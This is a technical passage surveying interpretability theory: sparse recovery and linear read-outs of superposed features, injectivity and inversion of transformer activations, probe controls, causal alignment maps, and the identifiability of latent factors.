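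Basis pursuit is one way to compute an approximate inverse. Suppose the observed activation is z = Au + e, where the noise e has length at most η. Among all vectors u′ with ‖Au′ − z‖ ≤ η, basis pursuit returns one with the smallest sum of absolute values, ‖u′‖₁. This is a convex problem, which standard algorithms solve in polynomial time. In the noiseless example of three directions in the plane, the sum is 1 for the explanation that uses the third feature and 1.4 for the one that uses the first two, so basis pursuit returns the sparse explanation.

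The main theorem states that if δ₂ₖ < √2 − 1 (about 0.41), then for every k-sparse u the answer û satisfies ‖û − u‖ ≤ Cη, where C depends only on δ₂ₖ. Without noise, recovery is exact. Candès, Romberg and Tao proved the first version in *Stable Signal Recovery from Incomplete and Inaccurate Measurements* and showed that no method can do fundamentally better against arbitrary noise of size η. According to *Topics in Compressed Sensing* (2009), Candès later sharpened the condition to the one given here.

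Random matrices, suitably scaled, satisfy the condition with high probability once n is at least a constant times k·log(m/k). Counting the bits needed to record which k of the m features are active roughly explains the logarithm. When k is much smaller than m, that number is roughly proportional to k·log(m/k). With m = 16,384 and k = 40, it is about 401 bits. If noise leaves each coordinate with 256 distinguishable levels, or eight bits, then 50 coordinates hold at most 400 bits, which is too few even for a perfect code.

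A more powerful decoder than basis pursuit would not remove the logarithm if we also want to handle vectors that are only approximately sparse. *Lower Bounds for Sparse Recovery* (2011) covers guarantees that the error is at most a constant times the distance from u to the nearest k-sparse vector, up to the choice of norms. Any matrix that allows such a guarantee needs at least a constant times k·log(m/k) rows. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) notes that this bound holds even for algorithms with unlimited computing power. Wu and Verdú quote a version with explicit constants for decoders that return a k-sparse vector whose error, measured by the sum of absolute values, is at most twice that of the best k-sparse approximation. With this guarantee, the example needs at least 103 dimensions.

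### Linear read-out

A linear decoder estimates each feature with its own linear read-out. In the plane example, using each feature's direction as the read-out weights gives the estimates 0.6, 0.8 and 1 when only the third feature is active. The first two should be 0, and their errors are called interference. Basis pursuit avoids these errors because it fits all the features jointly.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, ask how many dimensions a linear decoder needs to estimate every entry of every k-sparse u to within ε, when the entries lie between −1 and 1 and both A and the decoder's weights can be chosen freely. They prove that order k²·log m dimensions are enough, and that order (k²/log k)·log(m/k) are necessary when m is sufficiently large compared with k.

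The upper bound uses unit directions whose pairwise inner products are all smaller than ε/k in absolute value. At most k features interfere with any estimate, so the total error stays below ε. Random directions in n dimensions typically have inner products of about 1/√n, so making them as small as ε/k takes on the order of k²/ε² dimensions, multiplied by a factor logarithmic in the number of features so that the bound holds for every pair.

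The proof of the lower bound uses the m × m matrix of how strongly each read-out responds to each feature. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, but its rank is at most n. If n is too small, a theorem of Alon implies that every sufficiently large group of features contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k. Turán's theorem, from graph theory, then implies that there are enough of these pairs for some read-out to receive interference of this size from at least 2k features. For at least k of them, the interference has the same sign, so an input that activates those k features produces an error greater than ε.

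A similar k² appears in older guarantees for basis pursuit that depend only on the largest inner product between directions. That k² comes from the method of proof and can be avoided by using the restricted isometry property, whereas the k² for linear decoders can't be removed by a better proof. Garg and colleagues show that adding a bias and an increasing activation function such as ReLU to each read-out doesn't change the order of growth.

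The bound only requires each feature's read-out weights to be nearly perpendicular to the directions of the other features. The feature directions do not have to be perpendicular to one another. Garg and colleagues construct cases in which linear decoding works even though all the feature directions are nearly parallel to one another, and so are all the read-out weights.

The k² arises because the guarantee must hold for every input, including those on which all the interference adds up. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, considers a fixed set of k active features with randomly drawn directions. The interference terms then have random signs and mostly cancel, so their sum is around √(k/n). Order k·log m dimensions are therefore enough for all m estimates to be within ε with high probability.

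### The counts for 16,384 features

The table compares these requirements for m = 16,384 and k = 40, using natural logarithms. The first two counts are exact. The last three leave out constants, so they show only how the requirement grows.

| What the decoder must achieve | Decoder | Dimensions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recovery with probability one, no noise | Any measurable function | k + 1 | 41 |
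| Exact recovery of every k-sparse vector, no noise | Search over sets of features | 2k | 80 |
| Error proportional to the noise, for every k-sparse vector | Basis pursuit | k·log(m/k) | 240 |
| Every estimate within ε, with high probability over random directions | Linear | k·log m | 390 |
| Every estimate within ε, for every k-sparse vector | Linear | between (k²/log k)·log(m/k) and k²·log m | 2,600 to 15,500 |

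The constants can be large. An ε of 1/2 is just enough to separate a feature with value 1 from one with value 0. At this ε and without noise, Vompa's bound requires about 4,800 dimensions to keep the probability of any failure below 1%. The random construction in Garg and colleagues' proof needs about 248,000, far more than the 16,384 needed to give every feature its own dimension. Their lower bound doesn't strictly apply to this example, because its conditions require ε to be above 4.4, while a decoder that always outputs 0 is never off by more than 1. The figure of 2,600 therefore illustrates the growth rate and is not a proven minimum.

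Vompa's bound is also conservative. In his simulations, with up to 4,096 features and 24 active at once, a Gaussian approximation of the interference predicted the failure rate well when failures were rare. We can apply the same approximation to a layer with 2,048 dimensions, the width of Qwen 3.5-2B. If 40 of 16,384 on/off features are active and their directions are random, a linear read-out with a threshold of 0.5 would give about three false alarms per input. With a threshold of 0.6, it would make about 0.2 mistakes per input, counting both false alarms and misses.

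If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the best linear read-out of the same layer could explain at most one eighth of their variance. The two results are compatible because a feature that is active on one input in 400 has very little variance, so even small errors on the other 399 inputs add up to more than that variance. A linear read-out may therefore detect a rare feature even when it explains little of the variance.

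The directions in a trained network are unlikely to be random. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which often occur together and may have similar directions. The overlap helps a linear read-out when a text mentions both, but it could make the read-out falsely detect December when the text is about Christmas in July.

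## What language models retain about their input, and which decoders should count

*Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that, for almost every setting of a transformer language model's weights, different prompts give different activations. The activation then determines everything that the prompt determines. There is room for a different activation for every prompt because activations are vectors of real numbers, while the model's finite vocabulary and maximum prompt length allow only finitely many prompts. The result still needs proof because some parts of a transformer discard information. Layer normalisation, for example, rescales each vector to a standard mean and spread, so a vector and its double give almost the same result.

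### Why different prompts give different activations

The theorem covers decoder-only transformers, the usual design for text generators, in which the vector at each position depends only on the tokens up to that position. (The name has nothing to do with decoders in the sense of read-outs.) Let r(s; θ) be the last token's vector in the final layer, for prompt s and weights θ. Two different prompts s and t collide when

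h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(t; θ)‖²

is zero.

The proof relies on h being real-analytic, which means that near every point it equals a convergent power series. Polynomials and exponentials are real-analytic, and so are sums, products, compositions and quotients of real-analytic functions, provided the denominator is never zero. A transformer consists entirely of such operations if its activation function is also real-analytic. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, is real-analytic, but ReLU is not. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero. For example, (θ₁ − θ₂)² is zero only on a line, which has no area. A smooth function that isn't real-analytic could be zero on a whole region and positive elsewhere.

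We therefore need only one setting of the weights at which s and t have different vectors. If the prompts differ in length or in their last token, Nikolaou and colleagues set the weights of every layer to zero. Each layer adds its output to its input, so the last vector is then the embedding of the last token plus a vector for its position. They choose the embeddings and position vectors so that this sum differs between s and t. If the prompts differ only earlier, as "The film was wonderful" and "The film is wonderful" do, they make one attention head copy information from the first position where the prompts differ to the last position. In both cases h is not zero everywhere, so the settings at which s and t collide have volume zero. There are only finitely many pairs of prompts, so the settings at which at least one pair collides also have volume zero. Initial weights drawn from a distribution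 with a density, such as a Gaussian, therefore give different prompts different vectors with probability one.

For the earlier layers, *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) proves that either some pair of prompts collides whatever the weights are, or almost every setting of the weights keeps all prompts apart. The first case holds for token embeddings. Before any attention layer, the last vector depends only on the last token and its position, so the two film sentences always collide there.

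### Why training does not create collisions

Training changes the randomly drawn initial weights and might in principle push them towards a collision. One step of gradient descent replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss and η the step size. The collision set has volume zero, so the weights can land in it with positive probability only if the step maps a set of positive volume into a set of volume zero. This requires the determinant of the step's Jacobian to be zero on a set of positive volume.

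That determinant is also a real-analytic function of θ, so again one setting where it is nonzero is enough. Nikolaou and colleagues set all weights to zero. At that setting, the matrix of second derivatives of L has eigenvalues ‖w‖ and −‖w‖, each occurring d times, and its other eigenvalues are zero. Here d is the width of the network, and w is the difference between the uniform distribution over the vocabulary and the target distribution for the next token. The determinant is therefore (1 − η²‖w‖²)ᵈ, which is positive for any step size below 1 because ‖w‖ is less than 1. The weights thus still have a density after one step and, by repeating the argument, after any finite number of steps. The same holds if each step uses only a batch of the data, for any choice of batches.

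The argument treats weights and activations as exact real numbers. As von Strauss points out, it does not cover some common training techniques, such as gradient clipping and low-precision training. Finite precision also makes some collisions unavoidable. A vector of 2,048 numbers with 16 bits each has at most 2³²⁷⁶⁸ possible values. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more prompts of 2,190 tokens than that, so some of them must share a vector. But nearly all of these prompts are gibberish, and the count does not show whether two texts that people might write ever collide.

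### The search for collisions

To look for collisions in practice, Nikolaou and colleagues sampled 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, a mixed text collection and Python code, and compared the last-token vectors of all 5 billion pairs. They counted two vectors as colliding if they were less than 10⁻⁶ apart, and found no such pair in any model or layer. The table gives the smallest distances for four of the models.

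| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini-instruct | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

Von Strauss found that distances grow with depth in Llama and Qwen models because the vectors get longer. After he divided by a typical length for each layer, the distances stayed roughly constant, so the increase does not mean that later layers are easier to invert.

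Randomly sampled prompts usually differ in many words, so they are not a hard test. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore took the ten prompts with the closest vectors, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared the results, for GPT-2 Small and Gemma3-1B. Again, no pair came near the threshold. They report more than 343 billion pairs per model, but this figure fits only Gemma, whose vocabulary yields about 34 billion pairs for each of the ten prompts. GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens would give about 13 billion pairs in total.

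Rounding can cause collisions, depending on whether one rounds the weights or the activations. Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the weights of several models to four bits and found no collisions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance in the last layer rose from 1.274 to 2.281. (They do not explain why the full-precision figure differs from the 0.620 in the table above.) Von Strauss rounded the activations instead and found no collisions at eight bits but a small number at four bits, mostly in deeper layers. Rounding the weights produces a slightly different network whose activations can still take many values, whereas rounding the activations merges vectors that are close together. Von Strauss also measured how far the activation moves per changed token and found that the smallest movements shrink as prompts get longer. An inverse for long prompts therefore has a larger Lipschitz constant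 and tolerates less noise.

### Computing the prompt

A proof that the activation determines the prompt does not provide a way to find it, and trying every prompt is infeasible because GPT-2 has about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of 20 tokens. SIPIT, the algorithm of Nikolaou and colleagues, recovers the tokens one at a time from the vectors at every position of one layer. The first vector depends only on the first token, so SIPIT tries candidate tokens until one reproduces that vector. It then keeps this token fixed and finds the second in the same way, continuing to the end of the prompt. For 20 tokens, this takes at most about a million trials. SIPIT still recovers the prompt from noisy vectors if the error at each position is less than half the distance between the vectors of the two closest candidates.

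SIPIT uses gradients to choose which candidate tokens to try first. On 100 GPT-2 Small prompts of 20 tokens, a tenth of them random strings of tokens, it recovered every token and took 28 seconds per prompt on average. Trying candidates in random order also recovered every token but took 65 minutes. HardPrompts, an earlier gradient-based method, took 102 minutes and recovered none of the prompts. SIPIT also recovered all of 50 ten-token prompts from Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with weights rounded to four bits, taking 112 seconds on average for Mistral and 549 for Llama. It tried about 0.2% of the vocabulary in both models, but Llama's vocabulary is four times as large, so it tried about four times as many candidates there.

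Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, studied a variant that also uses the vectors at every position. Their method adjusts a free vector, which need not be the embedding of any token, until the model's output matches the target, and only then tests the tokens with the nearest embeddings. With 1,000 optimisation steps and 2,000 candidates, it recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts for GPT-2 Small exactly. With 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates, it recovered 97.5%. They attribute the improvement to the larger number of candidates, but the extra steps also helped, since 2,000 steps with 2,000 candidates recovered 84%. On a common set of 100 prompts, SIPIT recovered everything at 0.65 seconds per token, while their most accurate version recovered 96% at 30.6 seconds per token.

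The errors in this experiment came from the search, not from missing information. Most involved common words such as "the" and "and", whose embeddings have many close neighbours. After a wrong choice, the recovered text no longer reproduced the target vectors, and the accumulated mismatch was about ten orders of magnitude larger than for correct recoveries. This makes a failure detectable without knowing the original text.

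Although the last vector almost certainly determines every word of the input, recovering the text from that vector alone is much harder, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method to future work. *Rep2Text* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2025) trains a small network on 640,000 examples to convert the last vector into inputs for a second language model, which then writes out the text. For 16-token passages from Wikipedia, the word overlap with the original, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.46 for Llama-3.2-3B to 0.64 for Gemma-7B. Longer passages gave lower overlap. The decoder preserved the topic better, scoring between 0.86 and 0.92 when judged by a language model.

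### The argument that existence is trivial

These results support an argument that the existence of a read-out is not evidence of what a network has learned. The activation determines the text, and many concepts, such as the language of a text or whether it mentions a dog, are functions of the text. Recovering the text and then applying the function therefore gives an exact read-out of the concept. Since the theorem also holds for randomly initialised weights, this read-out exists before the network has learned anything.

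For example, suppose each prompt contains a 300-digit number. Its smallest prime factor is a function of the text, so an exact read-out exists even for an untrained network. But the read-out itself would have to recover the digits and then factor the number.

The claim that an activation determines the text up to and including its own token is well supported for prompts of ordinary length at ordinary precision. The vector at the third token cannot determine the fourth. The theorem, as stated, also does not cover averages over positions, such as those Klerings and colleagues used for tense. With coarse rounding or a lot of noise, the activation may no longer determine the text, and a read-out is then not guaranteed to exist.

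The claim that concepts are functions of the text fails more often. The theorem concerns prompts, not the latent factors behind them, and a text may not determine those factors. "The actors hit every note" can be in the past or present tense, and "Could you lift that box?" can be a request or a question about someone's strength. If 80% of the people who write the second sentence in a given context mean it as a request, no read-out of the writer's intent can be right more than 80% of the time in that context.

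The argument still applies to such concepts in a weaker form. If the activation and the text determine each other, the posterior distribution of the intent is the same given either one, so even an untrained network has a read-out that makes the best possible guess. On a finite dataset, a best guess and exact recovery can be indistinguishable. If no text occurs twice, a lookup table can reproduce any labels, even coin tosses, but it is useless for new texts.

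Nikolaou and colleagues see injectivity as good news for interpretability, because missing information cannot explain a probe's failure. They are right about failures, but injectivity also makes successes less informative. If any function may serve as a read-out, a successful one is guaranteed to exist. This guarantee depends on allowing all functions, so the usual reply is to restrict them.

### Usable information

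The mutual information between a concept and an activation is the average reduction in uncertainty about the concept, in bits, when an observer with unlimited computing power sees the activation. If every layer determines the text, it is the same at every layer and in both trained and untrained networks. It therefore cannot show that a network has made a concept easier to read.

Usable information, or V-information, replaces the ideal observer with a chosen class V of read-outs. Each read-out g in V takes an activation and returns a probability for every value of the concept. Let H_V(c | z) be the smallest average of −log₂ g(z)[c] that any g in V can achieve, where g(z)[c] is the probability that g gives to the correct value. Let H_V(c) be the corresponding minimum for read-outs in V that ignore the activation. The V-information is then

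I_V(z → c) = H_V(c) − H_V(c | z).

If V contains all functions, this is ordinary mutual information.

Suppose one coordinate, z₁, is 1 if a film review uses the word "wonderful" and −1 if it uses "dreadful". Another, z₂, is −1 if the review contains "not" and 1 otherwise. If we treat "not dreadful" as praise, a review is favourable exactly when z₁ = z₂. If all four combinations are equally common, the mutual information between the two coordinates and sentiment is one bit. But if V consists of linear probes (logistic regressions), the V-information is zero. Neither coordinate predicts sentiment on its own, so the best probe gives both sentiments a probability of one half for every review.

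Suppose the next layer contains the neurons ReLU(z₁ + z₂) and ReLU(−z₁ − z₂). Their sum is 2 for favourable reviews and 0 for unfavourable ones, so a linear probe on this layer can now recover the full bit, even though the layer adds no information about the text. Training can produce this kind of gain in usable information, and the triviality argument does not apply to it. The gain depends on the choice of V, however, since a small nonlinear probe would have recovered the bit one layer earlier.

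### Control tasks and description length

Two other methods, control tasks and description-length probes, measure how much the probe itself contributes to a decoding result. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) credits control tasks to Hewitt and Liang (2019) and description-length probes to Voita and Titov (2020).

In a control task, each word in the vocabulary gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. A probe can predict these labels only by memorising words. Its selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Suppose a nonlinear probe identifies parts of speech with 97% accuracy and scores 92% on the control task, while a linear probe scores 95% and 70%. The linear probe's selectivity is 25 points, compared with 5 for the nonlinear one, so its result is better evidence of what the activations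 encode, despite its lower accuracy.

This control works because words from the training data recur in the test data. Random labels for whole sentences would not carry over to new sentences, so every probe would score at chance and the control would be uninformative. For a property of sentences, such as tense, one would have to attach the random labels to something that recurs, for example the main verb.

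Description length is the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. Suppose there are 1,000 sentences, and past and present tense are equally common. Sending the tenses without using the activations takes 1,000 bits. To use the activations, the sender transmits the first ten labels directly, and both sides train the same probe on them. The probe's predictions are then used to encode the next batch, in which each label takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the probe gave that label. Both sides retrain on all the labels sent so far and continue with the next batch. If the probe learns tense from a few examples, the total may be far below 1,000 bits. For labels assigned by coin toss, the total stays at about 1,000 bits or more, however powerful the probe is, because earlier labels do not help predict later ones.

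A short description therefore requires a read-out that is easy to learn, not just one that exists. The read-out that factors 300-digit numbers would probably do badly on this measure, because a probe would have to learn factoring from examples. But the result depends on the type of probe and how one trains it, so one still has to choose both. Control tasks don't remove the need to choose either, and Sutter and colleagues consider the debate about how powerful a probe should be unresolved.

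The most direct control for testing what a network has learned is to run the same probe on the same architecture with random weights. If the probe does equally well there, its success is not evidence of learning.

### The non-linear representation dilemma

Sutter and colleagues show that the same difficulty affects methods that intervene on activations. Researchers using these methods hypothesise that the network computes some intermediate variable, such as whether two objects match. They train an alignment map, a reversible change of coordinates meant to place this variable in a few of the new coordinates. They then replace those coordinates with their values from another input, convert back and let the network continue. The score is how often the network's output matches that of the hypothesised algorithm after the same replacement.

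Their theorem states that if the alignment map can be any reversible function, some map achieves a perfect score for any algorithm and any network, under five assumptions:

- there are at most countably many inputs
- different inputs have different activations at every layer
- at every layer, some activation leads to each possible output
- the network is large enough to accommodate the algorithm's variables
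- the network solves the task.

Because no two inputs share an activation, a sufficiently flexible map can treat each input separately and send the altered activation to an activation that produces the desired output.

The experiments also cover networks that fail at the task, which the theorem does not. In one task, a network receives two pairs of objects and has to classify whether the objects match in both pairs or in neither. With linear alignment maps, the score for the hypothesis that the network compares each pair separately fell sharply in the third layer, which would suggest that the variables are no longer easy to manipulate there. With nonlinear maps, the score was near perfect in all three layers. On a network with random weights, the most complex maps still scored over 80%.

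The other main task uses sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The hypothesised variable is the order in which the names occur. Of the Pythia language models tested, those with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task, while those with 31 and 70 million did not. Nonlinear maps nevertheless aligned the algorithm with all of them, and did so perfectly for models of every size with random weights. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer alignment map fitted it almost perfectly from the start of training.

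Linear maps may miss variables that a network encodes nonlinearly, while unrestricted maps can find any variable in any network. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose between these extremes.

One reply is that the successful maps are overfitted, but the evidence for this is mixed. The maps worked on new test sentences, so they had not simply memorised the training set. But they scored poorly when the test sentences used names that did not occur in training. Generalisation of this kind is central to Geiger, Harding and Icard's *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025). They accept that an unrestricted map can show, in a minimal sense, that a network implements an algorithm, but argue that this is a good explanation only if it predicts behaviour on new inputs. For example, if a child can compare pairs of shapes and faces because she has learned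 a general rule about sameness, she should also be able to compare arrows.

Geiger and colleagues also argue that the maps in the theorem are contrived and hard to learn, since even multi-layer reversible networks failed to learn them. But the networks failed on only one of the three algorithms that Sutter and colleagues tested on the matching task, the one that copies the first object. Its score stayed near 50%, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to alignment maps that were too small. For the other two algorithms, nonlinear maps scored almost perfectly. The failure on new names therefore supports Geiger and colleagues' position better than the difficulty of learning the maps does.

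### Is linearity more than a convenience?

One reason to prefer linear read-outs, apart from convenience, is that the next layer of a network begins by taking weighted sums of the activations, so a single neuron can directly use a concept that a linear read-out recovers. This reason is strongest at the last layer, where the model applies only a normalisation, a linear map and a conversion to probabilities. Theorems about prediction, discussed later, also explain some linear structure there. Earlier layers are followed by more nonlinear steps, so restricting probes to linear ones underestimates what the network can still extract. In the film-review example, a linear probe finds no sentiment at one layer, but the network could still use the sentiment two layers later.

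The experiments also provide some support for linearity. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the linear maps' score rose roughly as the model's own accuracy did, while complex maps fitted equally well before and after the model learned the task. Sutter and colleagues say that this inclines them towards the linear representation hypothesis, but that they cannot argue for it formally. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, so the maps may have learned part of the task themselves.

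Geiger and colleagues write that nobody has yet found a nonlinearly encoded causal variable in a pretrained large language model. Csordás and colleagues did find nonlinear encoding in small recurrent networks that they trained to repeat sequences. These networks store each symbol as a direction and its position in the sequence as the vector's order of magnitude. Geiger and colleagues conclude that the right restriction probably varies between systems and tasks. On this view, linearity is a hypothesis about a particular network and should be tested against alternatives.

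Linear decoders can also give spurious results. A linear probe on 2,048-dimensional activations can fit any labels for 2,048 sentences whose activations are linearly independent, so only its accuracy on other sentences is informative. Interventions through linear maps can mislead too. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show this in *Parasite Features* with a construction similar to the one by Sevetlidis described earlier. They take a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects and add a neuron whose activation depends on whether the subject is a man or a woman, but which has no outgoing connections. The model's activation along a direction halfway between this neuron and the direction that controls verb number then depends on gender, and changing it also changes the verb. Replacing it with the value from a sentence about a woman can therefore make the model continue "The man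 next to the counter" with "are", as if it derived number from gender. They also found such spurious features in pretrained models, for grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

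## Identifiability: when activations alone determine the latent factors

Probes require labels, and alignment maps require a hypothesis about what the network computes. Suppose an analyst has only a large collection of activations, and knows neither the feature map f nor the latent factors of any input. Even if f has a stable, linear left inverse, whether the analyst can find it from the activations depends on what else they assume.

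### What identifiability means

A statistical model is identifiable if different parameter values always give different distributions of the observed data. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) illustrates this with a coin. The coin's probability of heads is identifiable because the share of heads approaches it over many tosses. But suppose a computer simulates the coin by drawing a hidden Gaussian number with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is positive. The probability of heads then depends only on the ratio μ/σ. It is about 69% both for μ = 1 and σ = 2 and for μ = 2 and σ = 4, so no number of tosses can distinguish the two cases. The parameters μ and σ are identifiable only up to a shared positive factor.

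A model of activations consists of a distribution for the latent factors u and a map f from factors to activations, which this literature calls the mixing. To define identifiability, we must specify which models are possible and which changes to a model we regard as harmless, such as reordering the factors. A model is identifiable up to those changes if every other possible model that gives the same distribution of activations differs from it only by a harmless change. Squires and Ravikumar stress that identifiability therefore depends on the class of possible models, the harmless changes and the particular model (or, equivalently, the distribution of activations it produces). For example, the same f may be identifiable among linear maps but not among all smooth maps.

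Identifiability does not depend on the algorithm that fits the model. When we ask whether a model is identifiable, we assume that we know the distribution of activations exactly, as if we had infinite data, and that the true model is among those we consider. Squires and Ravikumar leave open what happens when the true model is not among them.

### Statistical and structural identifiability

Researchers can check whether two training runs give the same representation, but seldom whether either has found the true factors. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, therefore define two kinds of identifiability. Both concern the representations produced by all the weight settings that minimise a network's expected loss. The representation is statistically identifiable if an allowed change, such as a rotation, turns any one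 of these representations into any other. It is structurally identifiable if an allowed change turns each of these representations into the true latent factors. Both definitions have a version that tolerates an error of up to ε.

Structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability, because two runs that both match the true factors also match each other. If the allowed transformations preserve distances and each run matches the true factors to within ε, the two runs match each other to within 2ε.

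A method can give consistent results without recovering the latent factors. Suppose tense u₁ and sentiment u₂ are independent, each equal to 1 or −1 with probability one half, and the activation is (2(u₁ + u₂), u₁ − u₂). Principal component analysis, which looks for perpendicular directions along which the data vary most, returns the two coordinates of the activation every time, because they are uncorrelated and the first has the larger variance. But each coordinate is a mixture of tense and sentiment.

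Nelson and colleagues measured how well pairs of separately trained networks agree, using the average distance between corresponding activations as a fraction of the diameter of the set of activations. For two runs of the language model Pythia-160M, this distance was 0.219 after the best reordering of coordinates, 0.150 after the best rotation (allowing reflection and rescaling) and 0.131 after the best linear map. For a pair of masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of their input, the three figures were 0.197, 0.109 and 0.036. After the best linear map, the error for the Pythia pair is thus more than three times that for these autoencoders, though Nelson and colleagues call the linear agreement between language models excellent. Even perfect agreement would not show whether the networks had recovered the true factors or, like principal component analysis in the example,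 the same mixtures of them.

### Rotating Gaussian factors

We saw earlier that rotating two independent standard Gaussian factors leaves their distribution unchanged. The reason is that their joint density,

p(u₁, u₂) = (1/2π)·e^(−(u₁² + u₂²)/2),

depends only on the distance of (u₁, u₂) from the origin. A rotation changes neither distances nor areas, so the rotated pair has the same density whatever the angle.

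Suppose the factors are the formality of a text and the strength of its praise, and one input has the activation (1, 1). If the mixing leaves the factors unchanged, both equal 1. If it rotates them by 45 degrees, undoing the rotation gives factor values of 1.41 and 0. The two models give different factor values for nearly every text but predict the same distribution of activations.

The problem affects every linear mixing of Gaussian factors. If z = Au, then z is Gaussian, and its distribution is determined by its mean and its covariance matrix AAᵀ. Replacing A with AR for any rotation R gives the covariance ARRᵀAᵀ, which equals AAᵀ because RRᵀ is the identity. With ten factors and ten coordinates, A has 100 entries, but the covariance matrix is symmetric and so has only 55 independent entries. The other 45 numbers needed to determine A are the angles that specify a rotation in ten dimensions.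 More data would improve the estimate of the 55 numbers but give no information about the other 45.

### Why independence is not enough when the mixing is nonlinear

The problem is specific to Gaussian distributions only when the mixing is linear. In *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) showed that if the mixing can be any smooth invertible map, there are always infinitely many ways to explain the data with independent factors. Their proof generalises a construction that Darmois published in the early 1950s.

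For an activation with two coordinates, the construction defines two new variables:

y₁ = P(Z₁ ≤ z₁)

y₂ = P(Z₂ ≤ z₂ | Z₁ = z₁).

For an activation with coordinates z₁ and z₂, we can define two new quantities, y₁ and y₂. The first, y₁, is the fraction of activations whose first coordinate is at most z₁. If the activations have a density, y₁ is uniform between 0 and 1. The second, y₂, is the fraction whose second coordinate is at most z₂, among activations with the same z₁. It is also uniform between 0 and 1 whatever z₁ is, so it is independent of y₁. If the density is positive and smooth, the pair (y₁, y₂) also determines (z₁, z₂), so the activations are a smooth invertible mixing of two independent factors. The same construction extends to more coordinates by conditioning each one on all the earlier ones.

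For example, suppose a review contains an amount u₁ of praise and an amount u₂ of complaint, measured in hundreds of words. Let them be independent, each with the exponential density e^(−u) for positive u. Let z₁ = u₁ + u₂ be the total length and z₂ = u₁ the amount of praise. The joint density of u₁ and u₂ is e^(−(u₁ + u₂)), which depends only on the total. Among reviews of a given length, the amount of praise is therefore equally likely to be anywhere from zero to the whole length. It follows that

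y₁ = 1 − (1 + z₁)e^(−z₁)

y₂ = z₂/z₁.

So the construction returns the length of the review, on a different scale, and the share of it that is praise. These two factors are also independent. A review with 300 words of praise and 100 of complaint has the activation (4, 3), and we can equally describe it as 400 words long and 75% praise. We cannot determine from the activations alone which pair of factors generated the review.

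Knowing the distribution of the true factors would not help. The function −ln(1 − y) turns a uniform variable into an exponential one, so applying it to y₁ and y₂ gives two independent exponential factors, like praise and complaint. But for the review above, their values are 2.39 and 1.39 instead of 3 and 1.

The result also depends on the order of the coordinates. If we start with z₂ instead, the construction returns 1 − e^(−u₁) and 1 − e^(−u₂), which are praise and complaint on a different scale. This works only because z₂ is one of the factors. If the coordinates were the sum and the difference of praise and complaint, neither order would recover them. As *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) points out, independence alone leads to the absurd conclusion that any observed variable could be one of the independent factors.

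*Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) adds that the construction gives independent variables even if the true factors are dependent. If nonlinear mixing is unrestricted, almost any distribution of activations is therefore consistent with independent factors, and a good fit is no evidence that the true factors are independent.

### Disentanglement without labels

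Disentanglement is the attempt to learn a representation in which each coordinate corresponds to one factor. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved an impossibility theorem for it in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. For two or more independent factors with any joint density, infinitely many invertible maps leave the distribution of the factors unchanged but make every new factor depend on every old one. A representation that separates the old factors perfectly must therefore mix the new ones. Both sets of factors can generate the same data, so an algorithm without labels cannot distinguish them.

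Gresele and colleagues describe a map that mixes independent factors without changing their joint distribution. It converts each factor to a standard Gaussian variable, rotates the result and converts back. For example, suppose two factors are uniform between 0 and 1 and have the values 0.9 and 0.5. The standard Gaussian values at the same percentiles are 1.28 and 0. A 45-degree rotation turns these into 0.91 and 0.91, which convert back to 0.82 and 0.82 on the uniform scale. Increasing only the first original factor increases both new ones. The new pair is still uniform on the square because the rotation does not change the Gaussian distribution. The same construction works for every distribution with independent factors and a density, so all of these distributions share the ambiguity of Gaussian factors.

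Locatello and colleagues leave open the possibility that disentanglement can work in practice, since real data may have structure that a method can exploit if its assumptions fit the data. They tested six existing methods, all variants of the variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a few random numbers and rebuilds the image from them. They trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets, using six strengths of regularisation and 50 random seeds. The seed and the regularisation strength seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels. The theorem does not predict how often this should happen, but the experiments suggest that the ambiguity is a problem in practice.

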